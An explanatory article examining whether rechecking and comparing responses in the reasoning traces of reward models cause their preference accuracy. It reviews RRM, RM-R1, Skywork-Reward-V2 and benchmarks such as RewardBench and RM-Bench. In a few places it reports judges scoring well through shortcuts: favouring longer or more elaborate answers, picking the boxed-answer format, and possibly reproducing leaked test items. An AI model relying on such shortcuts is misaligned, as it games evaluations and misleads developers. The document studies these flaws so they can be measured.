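# Whether self-checking and comparing responses make reasoning reward models more accurate judges of preference

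## How reward models judge, and what the reasoning ones add

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model or choose among its outputs. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses many thousands of times, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the language model against the reward model's scores instead of waiting for a person to judge each response. Since 2025 developers have also built reasoning reward models, which write a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. Their developers credit part of these models' accuracy to rechecking earlier steps and comparing the two responses, both of which are visible in the chain of thought. It is hard to tell from the outside whether checking and comparing produce the accuracy or only occur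 alongside it, because of how these models judge and how developers train and test them.

An example in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The first response, labelled correct, explains in one sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second, labelled wrong, is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The third repeats the wrong sentence and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

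A scalar reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and outputs one number. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single value. The scalar model in the example gave the correct response 4.48, the one-word error 4.47 and the longer error 4.66, so it barely separated the first two and ranked the longer error above the correct response.

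The usual way to read such scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. For the cat scores, the formula gives the correct response a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the one-word error and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the longer one.

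*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) averaged over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the objective leaves absolute scores unconstrained. More importantly, rewarding any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the data will lower the loss. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, the model learns to reward length whether or not the extra words add anything. The model scores each response separately, so the only comparison between them is the difference in their scores. It writes no text that a reader could examine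 for signs of checking or weighing.

A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge (LLM for large language model), keeps the layer that predicts words and gives its judgement as text. It can judge pointwise, scoring one response at a time, or pairwise, reading both responses in the same input and picking one. The output may be a single letter. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tried both a prompt that requires no explanation and one that tells the judge to write its own answer to the question, analyse both responses, and then decide. On the cat question, a judge given the second prompt would write something like "this illustrates superposition" before analysing the responses, and the one-word error would then stand out as a mismatch with that answer.

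A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the trace, before its verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built one because they found the reasoning of earlier generative judges often superficial. Their judge first sorts prompts into two types. For prompts that need maths, code or specialist knowledge, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the responses on those. A trace for the cat pair might define both physical terms, note that the responses differ in a single word, and tentatively favour the first. It might then reconsider, because the atom and the cat in the thought experiment are in fact entangled, and could end up choosing either response. Below, "reflection" means this kind of reconsideration.

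### Training on the verdict alone

Most of the training signal for such a judge is simple. In RM-R1 the judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same rule. Both train the judge with group relative policy optimization, in which it produces several outputs for one labelled pair, each a trace ending in a verdict. A program extracts the verdicts and checks them against the label. The method then compares each output's reward with the group's average, making every word in the above-average outputs more probable and every word in the others less probable.

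Suppose the judge writes eight outputs, and six match the label. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, the average is 0.5, so each match is 0.5 above average and each miss is 1.5 below. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.87, gives each match a training weight of +0.58 and each miss a weight of −1.73. If all eight match or all eight miss, every deviation is zero and that pair provides no training signal. Chen and colleagues also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

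This reward does not depend on the quality of the reasons. A trace that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward whether its argument is sound or false, and with only two possible verdicts, a false argument will often reach the right one. The training update also applies to the whole output, so the sentence that decided the verdict and a "wait" that led nowhere are adjusted by the same amount. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace the credit assignment problem to the reward arriving only at the last word, so that the method has to spread it over everything before.

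The reward can still reinforce useful reasoning. Over enough pairs, a kind of sentence that raises the chance of a match will appear in more of the successful outputs and become more probable, while a kind that has no effect should gain probability about as often as it loses it. So when a habit becomes more frequent in training, that is weak evidence that it helped. The evidence is weak because the samples are finite and because the same parameters produce many habits, so reinforcing one habit can make another more frequent too.

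The style of the reasons also comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained some versions of their judge on about 8,700 traces from stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had asked to justify the response labeled as preferred. They also tried a reward for correct formatting and saw no significant difference in performance.

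### What preference accuracy counts

Preference accuracy is the share of labelled pairs on which the judge picks the response labelled as better, so random guessing would score about 50%. A scalar model picks a response by giving it the higher score, and a pairwise judge picks one by naming it in the verdict.

However, chance accuracy depends on the judge's format. Tan and colleagues run each pairwise judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count contradictory verdicts as errors because many judges favour one position. A pairwise judge that guesses at random each time gets both orders right on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response gets both right on none. A scalar model that assigns random scores still gets 50%, because it scores each response separately and order cannot affect it. Tan and colleagues compare all their judges with 50%, which is the wrong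 chance level for the pairwise ones.

Labels come mainly from human choices or from answers that can be checked, for instance with a unit test for code or a known result in maths. Because people disagree, Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on some older sets of human preferences at 60 to 70%. Tan and colleagues prefer checkable answers for hard questions, where crowdworkers under time pressure may favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. Labels can also come from another language model, which is cheaper than either.

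Six benchmarks, or standard test sets, supply most of the accuracy figures.

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with a human-verified pair of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Nearly half are reasoning prompts, which pair correct code with buggy code, or a reference maths solution with a model's incorrect one. Tan and colleagues found that the strongest model had already reached 97% accuracy on these pairs in 2024.

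*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed as a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. They cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several right answers. Except on ties, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The labels come from a mixture of programs, majority votes, language models and manual checks.

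RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety with 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Its "hard" accuracy counts only comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues found that a leading scalar model of 2024 scored 46.6% on this measure, below the 50% expected from guessing.

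JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one objectively right and one wrong, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style to tell which is right. Tan and colleagues made a further 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 everyday scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness, with over 18,000 pairs of responses to real users' prompts. It also includes lists of responses in which the judge must rank the best one above all the others. The labels are based on GPT-4's scores and, on a sample of pairs, agreed with human annotators 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness.

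*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has a checkable answer and 32 responses.

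The test sets from 2024 are still in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) evaluates on JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, and *AdaJudge* (2026) evaluates on RM-Bench. However, the sets measure quite different things under the name of preference. A judge that becomes better at solving maths problems should score higher on JudgeBench but may not agree with Chatbot Arena votes any more often, so a claim that reasoning improves judgement of preference needs to specify whose preference or which kind of correctness.

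### Four claims in one

The statement that reasoning makes reward models better judges bundles together several claims, and each could be true without the others.

The broadest explanation is that writing any trace helps, because the model can work something out before it commits to a judgment. A judge could write out a solution and match each response against it, without checking its own work, and still do better than if it answered at once. In that case, a plain worked solution would help as much as a trace full of self-checking.

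A further claim is that reflection within the trace helps. This is true only if rechecking changes more provisional verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Rechecking could do harm on the cat pair, where a judge that brings up the entangled atom may then drop the verdict that matches the label.

Comparing responses in the trace might help for a different reason. If two responses differ only in one word, stating this in the trace directs the rest of the reasoning to that word, which determines which response is better. The alternative is to grade each response separately and then compare the grades.

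Finally, a judge might be more accurate because its input includes both responses, regardless of what it writes. A pairwise judge that answers with a single letter may still compare the responses internally, though its output would not show this. A pointwise judge is given only one response, so it cannot make that comparison even if it writes at length and rechecks its work.

Reflection and comparison both require a written reasoning trace, and comparison also requires the model to see both responses. A judge that writes out comparisons therefore differs from a scalar model in at least three ways: it writes a trace, sees both responses, and compares them. The two models may also differ in training data and size. A higher score could come from any of these differences.

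Finding that accurate judges reflect and compare more does not solve this problem. When different models are compared, the training that made the traces longer and more self-critical also changed other parts of how the model judges a pair. Pan and colleagues warn that benchmark gains may come from peculiarities of the training pipeline rather than better reasoning. The keyword counts in *Reward Reasoning Model* are correlations of this kind.

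Comparing traces within a single model does not solve the problem either, because a judge probably rechecks more when the pair is hard. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 easy pairs and 100 hard ones. It rechecks on 10 of the easy pairs and gets all 10 right, against 90% of the other 90. It rechecks on 80 of the hard pairs and gets 60% of them right, against 50% of the other 20. Rechecking goes with higher accuracy at both levels of difficulty, yet over all 200 pairs the judge is right 64% of the time when it rechecks and 83% when it does not. Conversely, if a judge rechecked mostly on easy pairs, rechecking would appear to help even if it never changed a verdict.

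## The case that self-checking and comparing improve judgement

*Reward Reasoning Model*, published in May 2025, makes the causal claim most directly. Some pairs of responses are easy to judge and others need long reasoning, but a scalar model spends about the same computation on both. The paper therefore trains a judge, RRM, that can write for as long as a pair needs. Training used no example traces and rewarded RRM only for picking the right response, yet afterwards it rechecked its reasoning and compared responses more often. If those habits did nothing for accuracy, it is hard to see why training on verdicts alone would make them more frequent.

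### From verdicts to habits

RRM's base models were Qwen models of several sizes that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its own reasoning model, R1. So they already wrote long traces, with plenty of rechecking, before anyone trained them as judges.

The RRM developers assembled about 420,000 preference pairs. The public collections Skywork-Reward and Tülu 3 supplied 80,000 each. For another 80,000, a small model wrote pairs of responses to Tülu 3 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better response in each pair. The remaining 180,000 came from questions with checkable answers, many of them in maths. Small models answered each question several times, and a program paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. In training, the 32-billion-parameter judge (RRM-32B) drew five of every eight pairs from Skywork-Reward, and the 7-billion-parameter judge didn't use the checkable questions at all.

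For each pair, the judge received the prompt, both responses, and instructions to weigh accuracy and helpfulness, ignore the responses' order and length, and never declare a tie. It then generated 16 outputs of up to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments) each. Each output was scored +1 or −1 for its verdict.

As the theory predicts, RRM-32B had its largest lead over a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the task where a judge has most to work out. When both had to find a correct answer among 32 responses to questions on maths, science and general knowledge, RRM-32B succeeded 77.4% of the time and the scalar model 55.8%. On PandaLM Test, where people wrote the labels, RRM-32B led by 78.8% to 76.6%. On RewardBench, it scored 91.2%, below the scalar model's 94.3%.

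To see what had changed in the traces, the developers counted how many contained certain keywords, both for RRM-32B and for its base model.

| Pattern | Examples of keywords | Base model | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | wait, verify, make sure, hold on | 52.75% | 63.28% |
| Comparison | more, compared to, between the two | 85.29% | 89.84% |
| Transition (changing approach) | alternatively, another way | 33.73% | 40.63% |
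| Breakdown (splitting up the problem) | break down, break this down | 16.86% | 8.40% |

They also compare a few traces. The base model tended to analyse each answer separately and then sum up, while RRM-32B went back and forth between the answers. They write that this iterative approach "appears to be a key factor in the superior performance of RRMs".

The percentages are consistent with samples of 512 traces for the trained judge and 510 for the base model (for example, 324 of 512 is 63.28%). With samples of that size, the rise in reflection is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rises in comparison and transition are only a little over two standard errors each.

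The bigger problem is that a keyword can appear without the behaviour it is meant to indicate. Any trace containing the word "more" counts as comparing, even if the judge only said that a recipe needs more salt. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls keyword matching a poor proxy, because a paragraph containing "wait" may or may not include a real reflective step. A trace also counts if a keyword appears even once, so longer traces are more likely to count under every heading. If every paragraph has the same chance of containing a reflection keyword, traces about a third longer would be enough to raise the share counted as reflection from 52.75% to 63.28%. Length can't explain everything, though, since the share counted as breakdown fell by half.

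The RRM developers took this kind of analysis partly from *SEAL* (2025), a study of models solving maths and coding problems, but its results suggest the opposite. SEAL sorts the paragraphs of a trace into reflection, transition and execution (ordinary working). According to *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), SEAL found that wrong answers contained more reflection and transition than right ones on problems of comparable difficulty. That is only a correlation, but SEAL's developers also steered the model towards execution. They measured how its internal activations differ between execution paragraphs and the other two kinds, then added that difference at each paragraph break as the model wrote.

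*SEAL* ran its experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the base model of the smaller RRM judge. Weakening reflection alone raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% on a set of maths problems and from 44.5% to 50.7% on a set of coding problems. Weakening execution instead cut the two scores to 65.0% and 27.5%. A judge may need reflection more than a solver does, because it has to find mistakes in others' answers. Still, *SEAL* changed how much the model reflected and measured the effect, whereas the RRM developers only counted keywords.

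### Room to write

One experiment varied the maximum number of tokens in the judge's reasoning trace. If the judge had not finished by the limit, the trace was cut off and the judge gave its verdict. The verdict was capped at 100 tokens to prevent further reasoning there, which was more than RRM-32B had used for a verdict on any RewardBench pair. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the permitted trace length for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

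This is much better evidence than the keyword counts, because only the limit changes while the model, its training and the test pairs stay the same. However, the cut itself may make the judge less accurate, because the judge learned to give verdicts at the end of finished traces and a short limit forces one in the middle of an argument.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem in RM-R1 by training a separate judge for each limit, from 512 to 8,192 tokens, with the same 14-billion-parameter base model, data and settings. Each judge was therefore trained and tested at the same limit. Average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB still rose as the limit increased.

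Together the two experiments make a good case that giving a judge more room to write helps, but they don't show what it should write. The judge might use the extra tokens to recheck its reasoning, to compare responses, or to finish a worked solution that would not fit into 512 tokens. Training also doesn't always favour longer traces. When Chen and colleagues tracked a 14-billion-parameter judge through reinforcement learning after distillation, its traces became shorter before they grew again, while its reward rose throughout.

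### Rubrics and worked solutions

RRM's developers let the judge find its own way of reasoning. Chen and colleagues prescribed one for RM-R1, because they thought ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning missed the differences between kinds of question. RM-R1 has to solve maths and coding prompts itself, and for chat prompts it has to write a rubric, or weighted list of criteria, and justify the weights. It also has to quote or summarise the responses as it compares them.

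The versions built on ordinary chat models go through distillation and then reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the traces for distillation, and about a quarter of the drafts were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. Chen and colleagues gave o3 the wrong drafts and the right answers, and had it write corrected versions.

They then built up the recipe step by step on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on RewardBench. The figures are percentages, and the average weights the four categories equally.

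| Training | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| RL with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| RL with rubrics and sorting of prompts | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then RL with both (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

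Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points between the top and bottom rows, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. Rubrics, sorting and distillation add 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 points. The standard error of each average is also about 0.6 points. All five versions judged the same pairs, so the differences between them should be less noisy than that, but any one of the three smaller gains could still be due to chance.

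The reasoning column is more informative. Sorting the prompts, the step that makes the judge solve maths and coding problems itself, raised reasoning accuracy by 2.1 points. Distillation then lowered it by 1.1 points and raised chat accuracy by 3.0, although Chen and colleagues describe distillation as helping across all categories.

None of these steps isolates the effect of checking or comparing. Even the plain prompt used for reinforcement learning without rubrics includes an instruction to compare the responses before giving a verdict.

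Another ablation removes the reasoning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the full data to output only the verdict, and it averaged 77.4% across the three benchmarks, against 81.2% for RM-R1. The gap was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RMB covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness, so the benefit is evidently not limited to questions with checkable answers. However, RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the verdict-only model.

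A smaller comparison avoids that difference. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the roughly 9,000 pairs used for distillation, one to imitate the traces and verdicts and the other to give only the verdicts. The copy that wrote traces scored 0.2 points higher on RewardBench, 1.5 higher on RM-Bench and 5.1 higher on RMB.

A result from Chen and colleagues bears on whether this copy did better because it wrote traces at test time or only because Claude and o3 had taught it what to look for. They took a distilled model and trained it further, on the full data, to give verdicts without traces. Its RMB score fell from 72.0% straight after distillation to 65.4%. Either writing the trace itself matters, or the further training erased what the model had learned from its teachers.

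### The mechanism and its premises

The results so far concern whether reasoning helps. The case that checking and comparing in particular should help rests on four premises, some better supported than others.

**Some errors only show up when a judge works through the response.** Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) state in *Think-RM* that short reasoning often fails to catch a single false statement in a fluent, well-organised response. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't easily run a ten-step calculation before writing the first word of its verdict. If it writes the steps down, each can build on the one before. Two results partly test this premise. Accuracy on reasoning prompts rose when Chen and colleagues made the judge solve the problem first, and RRM's clearest lead over a version trained to answer immediately is also on reasoning prompts. Both results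 support working through the problem, whether or not the judge then rechecks its work.

**A judge's first impression follows style.** RM-Bench can test this because it has "easy" comparisons, in which the right response is the more elaborate one, and "hard" comparisons, in which the wrong response is. Chen and colleagues report that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored 91.8% on the easy comparisons and 44.8% on the hard ones. The best RM-R1 judge scored 89.5% and 76.7%. Both scores matter because a judge that simply prefers plain answers will do well on the hard comparisons. One Tülu model in the same results scored 69.6% on hard and only 53.6% on easy. RM-R1 does well on both, so it hasn't just replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones. The scores are good evidence that many judges follow style, but weaker evidence that reasoning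 reduces this bias, because the models also differ in size, base model and training data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without distillation gave most weight to relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, objected to two symptoms on the longer list and chose the shorter one. It did better by picking a better criterion at the start and didn't reconsider anything afterwards, so the example supports rubrics more than reflection.

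**Rechecking can correct a judge's wrong first choice.** The evidence for this is anecdotal. In one RRM example, the user's notation could mean either exponentiation or multiplication. The base model read it as exponentiation and chose the first response. RRM-32B first read it the same way, but then wrote "But wait", went back to the user's wording, decided that multiplication was more likely and chose the second. Hong and colleagues show a judge leaning towards one of two recipes until it rechecks the ingredients and notices that the other has the right kind of soy sauce.

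Even people who favour reasoning judges give examples on the other side. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how long it takes to qualify as an accountant. One response said the education takes two to three years and then, a few lines later, about five. QwQ-32B, an untuned reasoning model, identified the contradiction, went back and forth several times, and chose that response because it was more detailed. The ReasonGRM judge identified the same contradiction and decided against the response without going back and forth.

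Its developers therefore prefer direct traces. They select training examples from the traces that reach the right verdict, scoring each one by multiplying the average probability the model gave to the words of the trace by the average probability it gave to the words of the answer. On three base models, training on traces chosen this way beat training on randomly chosen correct traces by 0.3 to 0.8 points on RewardBench. The gain is small, and the selection score measures the model's confidence in its words, so it tests hesitancy only indirectly.

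*ReflectRM* (2026) takes reflection further by having the same model analyse a pair of responses and then, as a separate task, judge which of two analyses is better. For RRM and RM-R1, it remains an assumption that rechecking improves judgement. The RRM developers give an example of their judge changing its verdict, but neither team counted how often rechecking corrects a wrong verdict and how often it overturns a right one.

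Directly comparing two responses plausibly helps a judge find the difference that matters when they differ in a single word or line of code, because seeing them side by side narrows the search. But both projects assume this benefit. RRM's comparison count rose by less than five points from an already high base, and its keywords include "more", which can appear without any comparison of the responses. All the judges in both projects saw two responses at once. A proper test would need a judge that sees both responses but grades them separately in its trace, and neither group trained one.

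## The case that the gains come from something else

A sceptic can accept that reasoning judges score well and that their traces contain a lot of rechecking and comparison, yet doubt that these habits cause the high scores. Reasoning judges usually also differ from the models they beat in their base model, preference data, teachers, training method and the computation used for each verdict. Any of these differences could raise accuracy on its own, and some would also make the traces longer and more self-critical. The sceptic doesn't have to show that any one of them explains the gains, only that together they leave little for the habits to explain.

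### Differences in training

A base model that has already learned to reason can solve more of the problems whose answers it has to judge. The same training also teaches it to write "wait" and start again, so accuracy and rechecking would go together in the finished judge even if the rechecking did nothing. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, one built on an ordinary Qwen chat model and the other on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. On RM-Bench's maths prompts, the version with the R1-trained base scores 83.9% and the other 67.0%. Both write traces, so having a trace can't explain the 17-point gap. The version with the R1-trained base scores lower on RM-Bench's chat and safety prompts, and on RewardBench it trails by 80.1% to 85.2%. The chat-model version also went through distillation,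 which complicates the comparison but should have narrowed the gap in maths.

Preference data could matter even more. A larger collection covers more kinds of mistake, and cleaner labels keep a model from learning the annotators' errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People carefully labelled a small part, language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples, and reward models filtered the rest for consistency. The team trained eight scalar models of at most 8 billion parameters on the resulting data, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

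Wu and colleagues list one of them in the same table as reasoning judges of similar size. Their own judge, F/S-RM, can answer immediately ("fast") or write a trace first ("slow"). The figures are percentages.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, slow | Reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
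| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | not listed |
| J1-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |

The scalar model leads on RewardBench and trails two of the three reasoning judges on RM-Bench. The JudgeBench scores were not all calculated the same way. The scalar model's score is the plain average of its scores on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, while F/S-RM's appears to count every pair equally, which gives knowledge questions the largest weight. A plain average would put F/S-RM at 75.7%, about two points ahead of the scalar model. J1's 42.0% probably comes from a stricter rule that counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders, since 42.0% would be worse than guessing if each order were scored separately.

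Even with that correction, a scalar model that writes no trace comes close to good reasoning judges of its size, so long traces aren't necessary for this level of accuracy. But Wu and colleagues trained F/S-RM on 20,000 pairs, while the scalar model had 26 million. A proponent of reasoning could argue that reasoning made up for the smaller dataset.

The effect of data is easier to see between two scalar models, each built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. An earlier Skywork model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 62.9% on JudgeBench, while its successor, trained on 26 million, scored 80.0%. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, well above the 76.7% of the best RM-R1 judge. So a judge can learn to resist style without any written reasoning. The base model also matters. Trained on the same pairs, the Llama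 version averages 85.8% over seven benchmarks, and a Qwen version of equal size averages 79.3%.

More data alone didn't produce these gains. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, the model did no better than one trained on the small starting set. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The way Skywork curated its data complicates the sceptic's argument. In one experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had guidelines for each pair raised it by 1.1, and those who could also check the responses with search engines, code execution and other language models raised it by 3.2. Checking seems to have helped the scalar model too, but people did it before training and the model learned from the results. The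 Skywork scores therefore count against the need for a written trace when the judge gives its verdict, but not against the value of checking.

A stronger teacher can also bring in outside knowledge. A preference label tells the student only which of two responses is better, while a teacher's trace explains why in hundreds of words. The student can learn from the trace which mistakes to look for, and it might keep that knowledge even if it later answered immediately. This knowledge could explain the gain in the RM-R1 experiment that trained two copies of a model on the same pairs, because only one copy saw the explanations from Claude and o3. Similarly, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes a rival judge's strength on knowledge and safety to its training mixture. That judge, GRAM-R², was trained on a mixture containing over a million external samples of preferences and reasoning.

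Finally, reasoning judges often get reinforcement learning while the models they are compared with get supervised training. Supervised training fits a model to fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts it where its own outputs fail. Wu and colleagues' experiments show how much the training stages can affect accuracy when every version writes a trace. They trained one 8-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning alone. Another first had supervised training that contained no reasoning, only practice in putting the correct letter first. That extra stage raised accuracy from 87.6% to 91.9% on RewardBench, from 83.4% to 88.2% on RM-Bench and from 70.7% to 72.4% on JudgeBench. With 4 billion parameters, the judge that skipped this stage often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1%, compared with 69.4% for the judge that had it.

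The reward also matters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares two judges that both reason before they answer and differ only in what training rewarded. One received the usual reward for a correct verdict, while the other had that reward multiplied by a score for its rationale. The paper reports a large gap between the judges and takes this as a sign that verdict-only training doesn't teach a reliable notion of correct code.

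### Differences at test time

A judge that writes a trace uses far more computation than one that doesn't. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wu and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for a fast verdict and 27 seconds for a slow one, about 230 times as long. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, and those passes could make the verdict more accurate whatever the trace contains.

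Voting shows that extra computation can make a judge more accurate without changing how it reasons. *Reward Reasoning Model* sampled 16 traces per pair and took the majority verdict, which raised the 7-billion-parameter judge from 82.2% to 84.8% on RewardBench and from 72.9% to 75.9% on PandaLM Test, although the individual traces contained no more checking than before. The 32-billion-parameter judge gained 0.7 and 1.4 points. These gains are too small for voting of this kind to explain the judge's lead of more than 20 points over a scalar model in picking correct answers out of 32 candidates. Still, a judge that takes 27 seconds should have to outperform other methods given the same amount of time.

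The mix of prompts in a benchmark also affects how large the benefit looks. If reasoning helps mostly in maths and code, a benchmark with many such prompts will show a large average gain in judging "preference". Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge gains 7.9 points on RM-Bench from writing a reasoning trace when every comparison counts equally, 6.8 points when the four domains count equally, and 1.3 points on chat and safety alone. A developer who needs a judge for ordinary conversation should expect a gain closer to 1.3 points.

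Judges can get some maths items in RewardBench right without doing the maths. Wu and colleagues mention a known flaw in the benchmark, which is that the preferred solution often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer". A judge can therefore learn to choose the box. They say this favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4, so a high score in the reasoning category may partly reflect familiarity with a format.

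The judge's training data may also include the test items. Many benchmarks reuse questions from older public tests, and a model trained on a question and its solution can reproduce the answer without working it out. A reasoning judge might benefit more than a scalar one, because it can write out the memorized solution and compare both responses with it.

Liu and colleagues checked their training data for leaked benchmark prompts and removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with one. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms, which implies that most were real overlaps and that public preference collections do contain benchmark prompts. A later search that used runs as short as five words and also covered the responses found no further contamination. Searches like this miss paraphrased questions and don't cover the base model's earlier training data. Leakage is therefore a real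 possibility, but these searches don't measure how much it adds to any reasoning judge's score. It could just as easily raise the score of a scalar model trained on 26 million public pairs.

### Counting "wait"

RRM's pattern count, which searches for words such as "wait", can be badly misleading. In one trace that RRM's developers print, the judge compares two solutions to a coding task that forbids loops and recursion. "Wait" appears five times in the printed excerpts. The last one introduces a reminder that the judge has to choose one answer, because the instructions forbid calling both good or neither good. The judge then chooses without rechecking either solution in that step.

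In its trace for the same task, the untrained base model rejects one solution on the grounds that its bitwise method doesn't apply to powers of three. That is a substantive objection to the code, whether or not it is right, but the printed excerpt contains no reflection keyword.

These errors probably aren't random. Random errors would only make a real connection between checking and accuracy harder to detect, but models trained on R1's traces pick up its habit of writing "wait" along with its skill at maths. A count of the word across different judges may therefore largely measure how closely each one is related to R1.

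### Reading the verdict of a judge that doesn't reason

Measuring what reasoning adds requires a comparison with a judge that doesn't reason, but that judge's verdicts can be hard to interpret. One method that takes little compute is to ask the model for a one-letter verdict and, without generating any text, take whichever verdict letter is more probable as the first token. This method always returns a letter, even if the model would have begun its response with "Let me work through both answers".

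Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how this affects the results. They ran five small judges, three of them Qwen3 models, on JudgeBench and on LLMBar, a set of short instruction-following comparisons. The prompt asked for exactly one character, and thinking mode was off. They read each verdict once from the first token and once from the text the judge wrote when allowed up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not finished. They showed every pair in both orders to count how often swapping the responses changed which one the judge preferred.

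The Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict in at least one response order on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model and on the letters or digits used to label the responses. Pooled over 924 such pairs, the first-token verdict changed to the other response 89.7% of the time when the order was reversed, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write before giving its verdict. In all but two of the 829 first-token changes, the method had picked whichever response came first in each order.

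The two methods differed in accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions and by at most 6.7 points. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50%, because it is right in exactly one of the two orders. On these undecided pairs, the judges were near chance with either method.

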